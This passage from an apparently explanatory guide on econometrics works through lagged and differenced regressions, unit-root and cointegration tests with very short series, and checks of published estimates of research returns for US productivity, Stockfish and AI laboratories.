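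The approximation for the bias of a correlation around a linear trend, −(2 + 4ρ)/n, puts this bias at about −0.6 for a random walk with ten observations. At one doubling a year, that corresponds to a spurious β of about 0.9 and, after multiplying by 1.67, a spurious λ of about 1.5, both larger than the estimates from the worked example. The approximation is crude for random walks, but it shows that the t statistic of 2.6 is no reason to reject the no-input model. The usual critical values do not apply to this regression, which is closely related to the error-correction form used in tests for cointegration.

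Collinearity between ln A and ln I also makes it hard to separate λ from β in this regression. Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a correlation of ρ between the two divides the effective sample size by 1/(1 − ρ²). For US productivity, a correlation of 0.974 reduces 67 yearly observations to about three. In the worked example, the correlation is 0.984 and the factor is 32, which reduces nine observations to about 0.3.

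The regression also fails if efficiency stays flat or falls in any period, because the logarithm of zero growth is minus infinity and negative growth has no logarithm. A benchmark record that stands for eleven months would produce months of zero growth, and remeasurement can make an efficiency series fall. Dropping these periods removes the slowest growth from the sample. Choosing intervals long enough that efficiency always rises sometimes produces an estimate, but Erdil and colleagues call this rather unprincipled. Longer intervals also conflict with the approximation behind the regression, which requires input to be nearly constant within each interval.

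Periods of slow but positive growth cause a milder problem. If true growth is 0.6 doublings and the measurement is off by 0.5 in either direction, measured growth is 1.1 or 0.1. The base-two logarithms of these are 0.1 and −3.3, compared with −0.7 for true growth, so one year with a large negative error can dominate the fit.

### Lags and longer differences

Research takes time to produce results, and nobody knows exactly how long. A new method may need a year of experiments and another year before a company uses it in a finished model. In levels this uncertainty hardly matters. Relating efficiency in the worked example to input two years earlier changes the slope only from 1.69 to 1.60. In changes, the choice of lag decides the result:

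| Delay between input and efficiency | Pairs of changes | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| One year | 8 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Two years | 7 | 1.14 | 0.44 |
| Three years | 6 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

With a two-year delay, the 95% interval runs from just above 0 to 2.3, so an analyst could report a significant effect. But this is the best of four attempts, each with fewer observations than the last. If the four tests were independent and research had no effect, at least one would be significant at the 5% level in 19% of cases. The two-year result would be stronger evidence if the analyst had chosen that delay beforehand, from records of how long projects take. Even then, the interval would include values well below and well above one.

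Cochrane (2018), in *A Brief Parable of Over-Differencing*, gives an example from economics in which differencing seems to have removed a real relation. Theory predicts that people hold less money when interest rates are high, so each unit of money circulates faster. In US data from 1959 to 2011, regressing this velocity on the interest rate gives a slope of 0.136 and an R² of 0.77. Regressing changes in velocity on changes in the interest rate gives a slope of 0.018 and an R² of 0.09. Cochrane attributes the drop to slow adjustment and measurement error, and notes that a one-quarter reporting delay would barely affect the regression in levels but would ruin the one in changes.

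This is a good argument against relying only on yearly changes, but it gives less support to the levels regression for AI research. Interest rates rose until about 1980 and then fell, and velocity rose and fell with them. Cochrane says that this amounts to basically two data points. Research input and algorithmic efficiency have only risen, so by the same count they provide one.

He suggests four-year differences to keep more of the signal. Over a longer interval, delayed effects have time to appear and true changes grow, while independent measurement errors still add only 2σ² to the variance of the difference. However, longer differences leave fewer separate intervals. Ten yearly observations contain seven three-year differences, but only three that do not overlap. If yearly changes are independent, neighbouring three-year differences have a correlation of two thirds because they share two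 years.

In the worked example, three-year differences give a slope of 0.10. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.50, slightly less than for yearly changes, but allowing for the overlap between differences raises it to about 0.62. Using only the three non-overlapping intervals gives a slope of 0.67 with a standard error of 2.3. Nine-year differences leave a single observation, 9.0 doublings of efficiency against 5.4 of input. The ratio of the two is the growth-rate estimate of r, which includes the whole trend again.

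Cochrane recommends stating in words which variation an estimate uses. The levels regression uses the fact that the field had more researchers and better algorithms at the end of the decade than at the beginning. The regression on yearly changes looks for whether efficiency improved more than usual in years when hiring was unusually fast. Only this second pattern could be evidence against the no-input model, but the Jones law can hold without it.

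The next table compares the choices. The standard errors come from the usual formula, except those for three-year changes, which are adjusted for overlap.

| Choice | What it assumes | What it discards | Worked example (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Only input makes efficiency trend | Nothing | 1.69 (0.09) |
| Time term | Other causes add up to a straight line, and efficiency returns to it | The shared trend, with 98.3% of input's variance | 0.16 (0.40) |
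| Yearly changes | The effect arrives within the year, and errors wander | The trend and the level of input | 0.00 (0.55) |
| Yearly changes, two-year delay | The analyst knows the delay in advance | The same, plus two of the nine pairs | 1.14 (0.44) |
| Three-year changes | Most of the effect arrives within three years | The trend and most of the separate intervals | 0.10 (0.62) |
| Jones-law regression | Efficiency rises in every period, and no other trending cause matters | Periods without growth | λ = 0.95 (0.37), β = 0.57 (0.21) |

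## Test for unit roots and cointegration with about ten observations

The choice between a time term and yearly changes depends on whether efficiency has a unit root, so econometricians usually test for one first. If efficiency and research input both have one, they then test for cointegration, meaning that some combination of the two keeps returning to a stable value. Clear evidence of cointegration would count against the no-input model, in which nothing pulls efficiency towards a level set by research input. With about ten observations, however, the tests have little power, and adding one lag can reverse their results.

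### Two tests with opposite null hypotheses

The *augmented Dickey-Fuller test* starts from the hypothesis that the series has a unit root. For a series with a trend, it fits the regression

Δy_t = a + c·t + γ·y_(t−1) + lagged changes + shock

where Δy_t is this year's change and γ equals ρ − 1, the persistence of the departures from trend minus one. If the series returns to its line, an unusually high value last year predicts an unusually small rise this year, so γ is negative. With a unit root, γ is zero. The lagged changes, which make the test "augmented", absorb serial correlation in the shocks.

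The t statistic for γ does not follow the usual t distribution, and rejecting the null hypothesis requires a more negative value. The formulas in MacKinnon's *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests* (2010) give a 5% critical value of −4.1 for nine yearly changes. They summarize simulations with at least 20 observations, so any value for a shorter series is an extrapolation.

The *KPSS test*, named after Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin, starts from the opposite hypothesis, that the series is trend-stationary. It fits a straight line and adds up the residuals from the first year onwards. If S_t is the running total in year t and T the number of observations, the statistic is

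KPSS = Σ S_t² / (T² · long-run variance of the residuals)

The running totals of the residuals stay small if the series keeps crossing its trend line, because positive and negative residuals cancel, but they grow if the series wanders. The long-run variance allows for serial correlation in the same way as Newey-West standard errors, so the analyst must again choose the number of lags. In long samples, a test statistic above 0.146 rejects trend-stationarity at the 5% level.

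Running both tests looks like a safeguard, since the answer seems clear if one test rejects its hypothesis and the other doesn't. These are the results for the worked example:

| Series | Dickey-Fuller, no lag | Dickey-Fuller, one lag | KPSS, no lag | KPSS, one lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research input | −1.0 | −9.0 | 0.224 | 0.135 |
| Efficiency | −1.4 | −4.0 | 0.117 | 0.084 |
| 5% critical value | −4.1 | −4.2 | 0.146 | 0.146 |

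Both tests indicate that research input has a unit root if they include no lags, but that it is trend-stationary if they include one. For the efficiency series, neither test rejects its null hypothesis with or without the lag, so the series is compatible with both a unit root and trend-stationarity.

The Dickey-Fuller statistic for input falls from −1.0 to −9.0 when the regression includes one lagged change. Input makes one smooth swing around its trend line, and a regression that fits four coefficients to eight observations can reproduce that swing almost exactly. The correct critical value is probably well below −4.2 because only four degrees of freedom remain, but ten values are too few to show whether input tends to return to its trend or did so by chance.

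### The best power that any test could have

A test's *power* is the probability that it rejects its null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false. A better test than Dickey-Fuller might have more of it, but there is a limit. Elliott, Rothenberg and Stock (1996), in *Efficient Tests for an Autoregressive Unit Root*, calculated the highest power that any unit-root test can reach in long samples with normally distributed shocks, provided that its result does not depend on the unknown trend. The limit depends on the sample size T and the persistence ρ only through the product T(ρ − 1). For a series with a linear trend, it reaches 50% when

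T(ρ − 1) = −13.5

With ten observations, errors with no persistence give a product of −10, which limits the test's power to about 27%. If half of each error carries over to the next year, the product is −5 and the limit is about 10%, barely above the 5% rate at which the test would reject a true unit root.

The equation also implies that we need 27 yearly observations for even odds of detecting a return to trend if ρ is 0.5, and 68 if it is 0.8. For the residuals of the worked example, ρ is 0.56 as estimated and 0.94 after the bias correction, so we would need 31 or 225 years of data. The ordinary Dickey-Fuller test needs about a quarter more observations than the best possible test.

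Elliott and colleagues' power limit is an approximation for long samples. Podivinsky and King (2000), in *The Exact Power Envelope of Tests for a Unit Root*, calculated the exact limit for 25 and 50 observations. The ten-observation column in the table below is a rough conversion that matches cases with the same T(ρ − 1).

| Persistence ρ | 10 observations, approximate | 25 observations | 50 observations |
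|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% | 7% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 6% | 12% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 46% | 96% |

With 25 observations, an existing test by Sargan and Bhargava comes within three percentage points of the limit at every persistence listed. Podivinsky and King conclude that more sophisticated tests would gain little and higher power requires more information.

Much of the loss comes from allowing for a trend. For a series without one, the limit reaches 50% at −7 instead of −13.5, so allowing for a trend is equivalent to discarding 48% of the data, as Marsh (2019) points out in *Properties of the power envelope*. Marsh explains that once the analyst has removed a straight line, a slight tendency to return to that line changes the data in almost the same way as slightly smaller shocks would. The test can't depend on the size of the shocks, which is unknown, so it also misses the tendency to return.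 Marsh finds that the loss can be smaller in short samples than in long ones, but efficiency and research input both trend, so analysts can't avoid the loss by leaving the trend out.

Extra lags reduce power further. In simulations with 100 observations and a persistence of 0.8, Elliott and colleagues' improved Dickey-Fuller test detected the return to trend in 61% of cases when a statistical criterion chose between three and eight lags. When the test always used eight lags, the rate was only 33%. With ten observations, each lag adds a coefficient to estimate and removes a year of data, so the regression has six degrees of freedom without lags, four with one lag, two with two and none with three.

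Leaving lags out is also risky. Measurement error makes a random walk look as if it returns to a trend line, because a score that is too high one year usually falls back the next. Elliott and colleagues simulated the kind of shocks that arise when a random walk is measured with independent noise. Even with at least three lags, their test wrongly rejected the unit root in 11% of cases when the noise had twice the variance of the yearly shocks, and in 58% when it had twenty times the variance. Noisy benchmark scores could therefore produce a false finding of trend-stationarity, and an analyst who believed it would add a time term and report an interval that is too narrow.

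### Trend breaks that look like unit roots

So far the alternative to a unit root has been a single straight line. If progress speeds up once and stays at the new rate, the series departs from any single line for years at a time. Suppose efficiency doubles once a year for four years and then twice a year for five, with no random errors. A straight line fitted to the ten values of log efficiency gives two positive residuals, then five negative ones, then three positive ones. These runs look like a random walk, although two straight segments fit the series exactly.

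Economists met this problem in data on national output. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that standard tests cannot reject a unit root when a series is actually stationary around a trend with one break, even in very long samples. When he modified the tests to allow for a sudden drop in 1929, they rejected a unit root in 11 of the 14 long US series that earlier work had tested. They also rejected one in postwar US output when he allowed for slower growth after the 1973 oil price shock.

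Perron chose the break dates from his knowledge of history and treated both events as external to the process under study. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* instead searches for the date, which requires stricter critical values because the search picks the date most favourable to rejecting a unit root. In postwar output data from seven countries, this approach failed to reject a unit root in five, including the United States. The conclusion for the US series therefore depended largely on whether the break date could be treated as known in advance.

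AI capabilities probably had such a break in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for one on four measures:

- its own Capabilities Index;
- METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, on a log scale;
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code and have five attempts to submit a working version.

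The analysts fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, one was a pair of lines for reasoning and other models, and one was a line with a bend where it best fitted the data. The other five were smooth curves that accelerate, the most extreme being a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. To compare the curves, they fitted each one to the early data, measured how well it predicted the following six months, added one observation, and repeated this until the data ran out.

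On the first three measures, progress from 2023 onward had clearly accelerated rather than following a single straight line. Two separate lines predicted best overall, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and a trend two to three times as steep. Several smooth accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, the single line predicted best. That may be because developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions, or because the index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

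The results held up under four ways of preparing the data, and the acceleration on the first three measures is large. However, all eight candidates are fixed curves plus errors. The comparison omits a random walk with drift, which matters for choosing between a time term and differencing because such a walk can also bend when several large shocks happen to occur in a row. The evidence for faster progress is therefore stronger than the evidence that progress follows two fixed lines. Like OpenAI's loss record, the measures reflect larger computers as well as better algorithms, so a break in capabilities is not necessarily a break in A.

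An analyst with ten yearly observations could follow Perron and allow the level and slope to change in 2024, but the Dickey-Fuller regression would then have at least five coefficients and nine observations. Perron could also treat the crash of 1929 as an outside event, whereas the 2024 break would represent reasoning models, which came from AI research. Allowing for that break would remove from the data some of the progress that research input is supposed to explain.

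### The Engle-Granger test

Cointegration tests ask whether efficiency and research input wander together. The best-known one, by Engle and Granger, takes the residuals e of the levels regression and applies a Dickey-Fuller test to them:

Δe_t = γ·e_(t−1) + shock

The null hypothesis is that the two series are not cointegrated, so the residuals wander and γ is zero. In the worked example, γ is −0.43 with a standard error of 0.29, which gives a statistic of −1.5. For two series, the 5% critical value from MacKinnon's formula is

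−3.336 − 6.110/T − 6.823/T²

With the nine changes in the worked example, the critical value is −4.1. It is so far from zero because least squares finds the combination of the two series with the smallest residuals, which makes even the residuals of unrelated series look fairly stable.

The test therefore does not reject "no cointegration", but it would have been unlikely to do so even if the series were cointegrated. If every departure from the line disappeared within a year, γ would be about −1, its standard error about one third and the statistic about −3, still short of −4.1. For the test to reject, the residuals would usually have to overshoot, so that a year above the line tended to be followed by a year below it.

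The result varies with the specification:

| Version, worked example | Statistic | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency regressed on input | −1.5 | −4.1 |
| Input regressed on efficiency | −1.6 | −4.1 |
| With a time term | −1.7 | −5.0 |
| With one lagged change | −3.9 | −4.2 |

MacKinnon suggests repeating the test with the other series on the left-hand side, especially when the result is close. He also warns that the first two critical values assume series without drift and can mislead if there is any. Drift makes little difference in this example because input rises almost in a straight line, so regressing on it is much like removing a trend, and the critical value for a single series with a trend is also −4.1. The lag matters far more, since including one lagged change moves the statistic from far from significant to just short of significance. As in the Dickey-Fuller tests,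 this happens because the residuals follow a smooth wave.

Even a significant cointegration result could mislead. Suppose efficiency (y) and input (x) are unrelated and both trend-stationary, with trends of 1.0 and 0.6 doublings a year. The combination y − (1.0/0.6)·x has no trend, only the stationary errors of the two series. In a long enough sample, the Engle-Granger test without a time term will therefore indicate cointegration every time. Cointegration is evidence of a relation only if each series has a unit root, and the analyst has to establish this first with unit-root tests that have a power of 5% to 10%.

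*The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) tests for cointegration between patents in artificial intelligence, AI-enhanced robots and traditional robots. It regresses the three series on one another in pairs within each country and applies the augmented Dickey-Fuller test to the residuals, which makes at least three tests per country. In a study of ten countries using this approach, one or two of the thirty tests would indicate cointegration by chance at the 5% level, even if the critical values were exactly right.

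### Johansen's method and the bounds test

The usual alternatives have more parameters or rely on critical values from much longer samples. *Johansen's method* treats all the series symmetrically and can find several stable combinations at once. It estimates a system that *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) writes, for a list of series y, as

Δy_t = α·β′·y_(t−1) + lagged changes + shocks

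Here β′ (unrelated to the β of the Jones law) holds the weights of the stable combinations, and α holds the speeds at which each series responds to a departure. With two series, one stable combination, one lagged change and a constant in each equation, the system has nine coefficients, plus two variances and one covariance for the shocks. Ten years of data leave eight usable years, or sixteen values, for estimating all twelve parameters. Johansen's critical values come from long-sample theory, and in short samples the test tends to indicate cointegration too often.

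The *bounds test*, which Pesaran, Shin and Smith introduced in 2001, uses a single equation to check whether last year's levels of both series help to explain this year's change in efficiency. It has two critical values, one for stationary series and one for series with unit roots. A statistic above both indicates a relation in levels, one below both does not, and one in between is inconclusive. The analyst therefore doesn't have to test for unit roots first. However, "stationary" here means stationary around whatever trend the equation includes, and the bounds again assume long samples. Stewart (2010), in *Finite Sample Sensitivity of the Critical Value of an F-test for Cointegration*, examined a closely related test and found that in finite samples the correct critical value depends on the serial correlation and the number of lags in the process that generated the data, neither of which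 the analyst knows.

Reversing the null hypothesis does not help much. *Extended Critical Values for a Simple Test for Cointegration* (Sephton, 1994) supplies critical values for a relative of the KPSS test that takes cointegration as its null. With ten observations, this test will often fail to reject cointegration, just as the Engle-Granger test will often fail to reject no cointegration, so an analyst could get either conclusion by choosing the test.

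The standard sequence of tests makes this worse. An analyst fails to reject a unit root in each series, fails to reject "no cointegration", and then estimates a model in yearly changes. In the worked example, that model gives a slope of zero. The analyst has treated each failure to reject as a finding, although the tests would probably have failed to reject even if the null hypotheses were false. If the series are cointegrated, a model in changes generally omits the term that restores the long-run relation, as *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* notes, and that term is the effect of interest in this literature.

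### The Jones law as an error-correction model

The connection between cointegration and r comes directly from the Jones law. With natural logarithms and r = λ/β, the law becomes

d(log A)/dt = θ · e^(−β(log A − r·log I))

In balanced growth, efficiency grows at a constant rate g, so log A − r·log I must be constant. Call this constant c. Then g = θ · e^(−βc), and dividing the law by this equation removes θ:

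d(log A)/dt = g · e^(−β(log A − r·log I − c))

For small departures from balanced growth, e^(−z) is approximately 1 − z, which gives

d(log A)/dt = g · [1 − β(log A − r·log I − c)]

Econometricians call such an equation an *error-correction model*. The expression log A − r·log I − c is the gap between efficiency and the level that research input can sustain. If efficiency is 10% above that level and β is 0.5, it grows about 5% more slowly than usual, so a growth rate of 40% a year falls to 38%. If input keeps growing steadily, the gap shrinks at the rate βg and has a half-life of

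half-life = ln 2 / (βg)

Since ln 2/g is the time in which efficiency doubles, the half-life is simply the doubling time divided by β.

When log I has a unit root and θ is constant, the law with positive β and λ predicts that log A and log I are cointegrated, with r as the coefficient in the levels regression. If λ and β are both zero, efficiency grows at the rate g plus shocks and there is no gap to close, so the two series are not cointegrated. In principle, a cointegration test can therefore test the no-input model, and it has a sounder basis than the t statistic of the levels regression.

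The error-correction equation also provides a test for cointegration. In the worked example, regressing the yearly change in efficiency on the previous year's efficiency and input gives coefficients of −0.50 for efficiency (standard error 0.14) and 0.83 for input (0.23). Their ratio is 1.66, which is again the ratio of the growth rates, and the gap closes by half each year. The t statistic on past efficiency is −3.7, which would be significant by ordinary standards, but testing the hypothesis of no cointegration requires special critical values, such as those in *Distributions of error correction tests for cointegration* (Ericsson and MacKinnon, 2002). Because the input is so close to a straight line, the Dickey-Fuller critical value of −4.1 is a reasonable guide, and the statistic falls short of it. Still, −3.7 is much nearer to significance than the −1.5 from the Engle-Granger test without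 lags, although both methods test for the same tendency in the same ten pairs of numbers.

### Half-lives in three fields

The amount of data such a test needs depends on the half-life, which we can calculate from Erdil and colleagues' estimates of β. They used maximum likelihood for the first two fields below, and one growth rate and a prior distribution for computer vision. T(ρ − 1) cannot get further from zero than −βg times the number of years covered, however often we observe the series. For the power limit to reach 50%, the data must therefore span at least 13.5/(βg) years, or about 19.5 half-lives.

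| Field | β | g per year | Half-life | Span of the data | Span needed for 50% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 5.42 | 0.0141 | 9 years | 66 years | About 180 years |
| Stockfish | 0.476 | 0.55 | 2.6 years | 11 years | About 52 years |
| Computer vision | 0.985 (0.22 to 4.05) | 0.92 | 0.76 years (0.2 to 3.3) | 10 years | About 15 years (4 to 65) |

The ranges for computer vision come from the 90% interval for β. If β is near the top of that interval, the field may already have enough years of data, but its output series is a single growth rate, so there are no departures to test. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of efficiency, but they cover only about four half-lives. More measurements per year reduce the noise in each estimate but don't add time in which a departure could fade.

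These spans are optimistic because they come from the limit for a single observed series, whereas a cointegration test must also estimate r. If an analyst knew r in advance, there would be no trend to remove and about ten half-lives would be enough, but there would also be little reason to run the regression.

### If the pace of research drifts

The prediction of cointegration depends on a constant θ. From g = θ · e^(−βc), the stable value is

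c = (ln θ − ln g)/β

A lasting 10% rise in θ therefore raises the sustainable level of efficiency by about 10% if β is 1, by 21% if β is 0.5 and by a factor of 2.6 if β is 0.1. If ln θ follows a random walk, c is also nonstationary, and so is log A − r·log I. Efficiency and measured input are then not cointegrated, even though the Jones law holds in every year and research causes all the progress.

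θ is likely to drift because it contains everything that affects progress and is missing from the input measure. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort as the average growth of its inputs, including human researchers and experimental compute, weighted by each input's share of spending. An analyst who counts only researchers leaves the effect of compute in θ, and cointegration would then have to involve three series instead of two. A new line of research that makes every experiment more productive, as neural networks did for Stockfish, also shifts θ.

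If θ instead grows at a steady rate, efficiency and input can still be cointegrated around a time trend, but the ratio of their growth rates overstates r, as it does when growing compute accounts for part of the progress. Adding a time term could in principle separate the effect of research from that of rising θ, but it would remove nearly all the variation in input and make the critical value for cointegration stricter, at −5.0.

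Failing to find cointegration is weak evidence against the Jones law, because the test has little power and the law implies cointegration only if the input measure omits nothing important.

### The same dispute in growth economics

Growth economists have argued over similar tests with much longer series. As Erdil and colleagues note, Paul Romer's 1990 model of growth corresponds to β = 0 and λ = 1, so doubling the number of researchers should double the growth rate of productivity. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the number of US scientists and engineers in research had risen about fivefold since 1950 while productivity growth had not risen. He proposed a positive β instead. His theory, which economists call *semi-endogenous growth*, predicts a long-run relation between the levels of productivity and research input.

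A rival, *Schumpeterian* theory keeps β at zero but assumes that a larger economy has more products to improve, so research effort is spread across more of them. Growth then depends on research input relative to the number of products. The theory predicts that these two are cointegrated, while productivity and research input need not be. Joonkyung Ha and Peter Howitt compared the two theories in 2007 on about half a century of US data and favoured the Schumpeterian one. Jakob Madsen reached a similar conclusion in 2008 with data from OECD countries. Dierk Herzer later published a critical review of this literature and new tests of both theories.

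If the half-life for US productivity is nine years, half a century covers between five and six half-lives, and T(ρ − 1) is about −4. Even the best possible single-country test would then have less than a 10% chance of detecting the relation that Jones's theory predicts. We should therefore expect not to find the relation in US data, whether or not the theory is true. Panels of countries add observations, but countries share technology and business cycles, so the gain is smaller than the number of countries suggests.

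Cointegration models have also produced estimates that conflict with a positive β. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier studies of how new ideas depend on research effort and on the existing stock of ideas. For a 2006 cointegration model by Abdih and Joutz, it reports an exponent of 0.21 on research effort and 1.44 on the existing stock. In the Jones law, the second exponent corresponds to β = 1 − 1.44 = −0.44. Each discovery would then make the next one easier, and departures from balanced growth would widen instead of closing. Other studies in the list put the exponent on the existing stock between 0.02 and 1.19, or β between 0.98 and −0.19, so the sign of β is in dispute even in fields with decades of data.

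## Apply the checks to published estimates: US productivity, computer chess and AI laboratories

### US productivity, 1948 to 2014

Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared US total factor productivity with research input. They measured research input by dividing national investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of such men the money could have hired. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so the ratio of the growth rates is 0.27.

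Bloom and his co-authors read such figures as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. They define research productivity as the growth rate of total factor productivity divided by the number of researchers. Their working paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. They note that the rise in effort contributes a factor of 23 to this fall by construction, and slower growth contributes a factor of less than two.

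A falling ratio could therefore mean either that each researcher contributes less than before, or that the no-input model is true and the ratio falls because steady growth is divided by a rising number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is one to get r from the ratio. The 2020 article then puts β at about 3.1, which makes r 0.32. The working paper applies the same division to single technologies and gets a β of 0.2 for the density of computer chips (r = 5) and up to 7.2 for corn yields (r = 0.14).

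Erdil and colleagues estimated λ from the productivity data. They added random shocks to the Jones law, searched for the parameter values that make the observed series most likely, and repeated the fit on 100 resampled data sets to get standard errors.

| US productivity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 5.42 | 2.51 |
| λ | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| r = λ/β | 0.245 | 17.4 (infinite in theory) |
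| r, using only resamples with λ above zero | 0.251 | 0.056 |

The standard error of r is very large because β is close to zero in some resamples, and dividing by it gives extreme values. In six of the 100 resamples λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Without those six, r looks precise. The two exponents are each estimated imprecisely, because the correlation of 0.974 between research input and productivity leaves only about three effective observations for telling them apart. But the two estimates rise and fall together, so this imprecision does not carry over to their ratio.

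Erdil and colleagues tested the no-input model by refitting the law with λ fixed at zero and comparing the two likelihoods. The p-value was 0.13, meaning the data were only about three times as likely under the full law as under the no-input model. Counting the negative values among the resamples gives a p-value of about 0.06. Neither is significant at the 5% level. They conclude that the data are only weak evidence that this measure of input affects productivity, and that anyone who believes it does must have other reasons.

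After the checks, we can conclude only that r is about a quarter if these researchers do drive US productivity. That would be far below one, and also below the lower threshold for a whole economy, where capital grows along with productivity and helps growth accelerate.

In September 2021, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues had already objected, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, that total factor productivity is a poor measure of innovation. By that measure, Italy has made no technological progress since 1970, although its real output per person has doubled. They also showed that estimates of research productivity depend heavily on the unit used to count ideas. Research productivity in chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 if each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number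 of transistors.

Bloom and his co-authors replied that ideas have no natural unit and that their main point stands: "exponential growth in productivity is getting harder to achieve". They added that linear growth, where it has occurred, strengthens this point. They said their finding could be wrong only if as many researchers of constant quality worked on chips in 1975 as in 2005, and asked whether anyone really believes that.

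The reply is convincing about the units but does not address the no-input model. Research input surely rose, but the estimate of r depends on whether growth would have been slower without that rise. Erdil and colleagues think their weak result strengthens the critics' complaints about the input measure, since a good fit would have been some evidence for that measure.

### Stockfish, 2013 to 2024

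The chess program Stockfish offers a better test, because its research input and its efficiency are much less closely correlated. Erdil and colleagues derived efficiency from the program's playing strength. Faster computation raises a chess program's rating by a known amount, so they could convert a rating gain into an equivalent saving in computer time, with about 99 points counting as one doubling of efficiency. They measured research input in experiments rather than people, using the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out changes to the program. They had 255 values of efficiency and a daily series of input.

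| Stockfish | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

Here the likelihood test rejects the no-input model with a p-value of 0.004. It can do so because the number of tests sometimes moves away from its trend. With λ at 0.39, doubling the number of tests makes efficiency grow 31% faster, whereas under the no-input model it makes no difference. The two models therefore predict different growth when a busy period is followed by a quiet one. The data could not separate them if both series were straight lines. Frequent measurements help because a three-month burst of testing would almost disappear in a yearly average, but they help only if the input varies.

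The ratio of growth rates badly overestimates r here. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which gives 2.4, almost three times the fitted r. With r at 0.825, input growth of 23% can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, so Stockfish was improving much faster than its balanced rate. At the average growth rates, the fitted law implies that efficiency growth was slowing by about 16% a year. Using the ratio to estimate r assumes that this temporary speed is permanent. It would also put r well above the threshold of one, while the fitted value is slightly below it, though by little more than one standard error.

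Erdil and colleagues also fitted both models to the first 80% of the observations and compared their predictions for the rest. The full law's log-likelihood on the later data was higher by 2.79 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms), so those data were about 16 times as likely under the full law. The researchers acknowledge that this is a slight advantage over some 50 observations.

The analysts deliberately split the data at 80% so that the first part would include the 2020 jump in efficiency, which came with neural networks. If the jump had fallen in the later part, both models would have given large shocks a very low probability, and whichever happened to allow for slightly larger ones would have won the comparison. The choice was sensible, but the analysts made it after seeing the series. Even the final model, which allows for sudden upward jumps, rarely produces one of that size in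 simulations. And if the idea for the neural network came from research outside Stockfish, the number of tests on Fishtest cannot explain the largest single gain in the series.

A harder problem is *endogeneity*, meaning that research input may itself respond to progress. Suppose somebody finds a promising approach. Developers run more tests to try variants of it, and efficiency also rises because the approach was good. The regression then attributes to the tests a gain that the idea would have brought anyway, and its estimate of λ is too high. If developers instead test more when progress stalls, the estimate is too low. The usual remedy is an *instrument*, a variable that changes research input but affects progress in no other way. A long outage of the testing servers might qualify. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument but found none that both had enough data and was plausibly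 valid.

The exact p-value is also open to doubt, because it assumes that shocks in separate periods are independent and relies on a long-sample distribution that may not hold when efficiency is the sum of its own past shocks. The resampling gives a λ five standard errors from zero, while a p-value of 0.004 corresponds to fewer than three, so the standard errors in the table are probably too small. Erdil and colleagues think that extra controls or a different specification could overturn the result. Still, this is the only one of their software cases in which the data could have rejected the no-input model, and they did reject it.

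### Compute and labour at four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assembled yearly data up to 2024 on four of the companies that build the leading AI systems: DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023). They estimated how far compute can replace labour in research, which determines whether r matters, but they did not estimate r itself.

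The measure is the *elasticity of substitution*, s. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimizing company raises its ratio of compute to labour by s%. If s is above one, automated researchers can make up for scarce compute, and the threshold for r is one. If s is below one, they cannot, and acceleration requires a negative β. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible because it would make progress explode even with a fixed human staff.

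Let K_res be research compute, H headcount, w the wage and p the price of compute. The first of their two regressions is

ln(K_res/H) = constant + s · ln(w/p)

The other allows for the possibility that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. What counts is then the number of experiments near the size of the leading model, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute, K_train. This adds a term:

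ln(K_res/H) = constant + s · ln(w/p) + (1 − s) · ln K_train

Both regressions give each company its own constant, but their results contradict each other. In the first, s is 2.58 with an R² of 0.86, so compute and labour replace each other easily. In the second, s is −0.10 with an R² of 0.98. The model doesn't allow a negative s, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If s is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

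The way Whitfill and Wu measured research compute could produce the second result by itself. Companies do not publish it, so they started from a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and set K_res to one third of K_train for every company and year. Substitute this into the second regression and call the coefficient on training compute c:

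ln K_train − ln 3 − ln H = constant + s · ln(w/p) + c · ln K_train

Training compute now stands on both sides. Moving it to the right and reversing the signs gives

ln H = constant − s · ln(w/p) + (1 − c) · ln K_train

Least squares gives the same s and c in either form, because the residuals differ only in sign. The regression therefore shows only how headcount moved with prices and training compute, and contains no information about how many experiments the companies ran.

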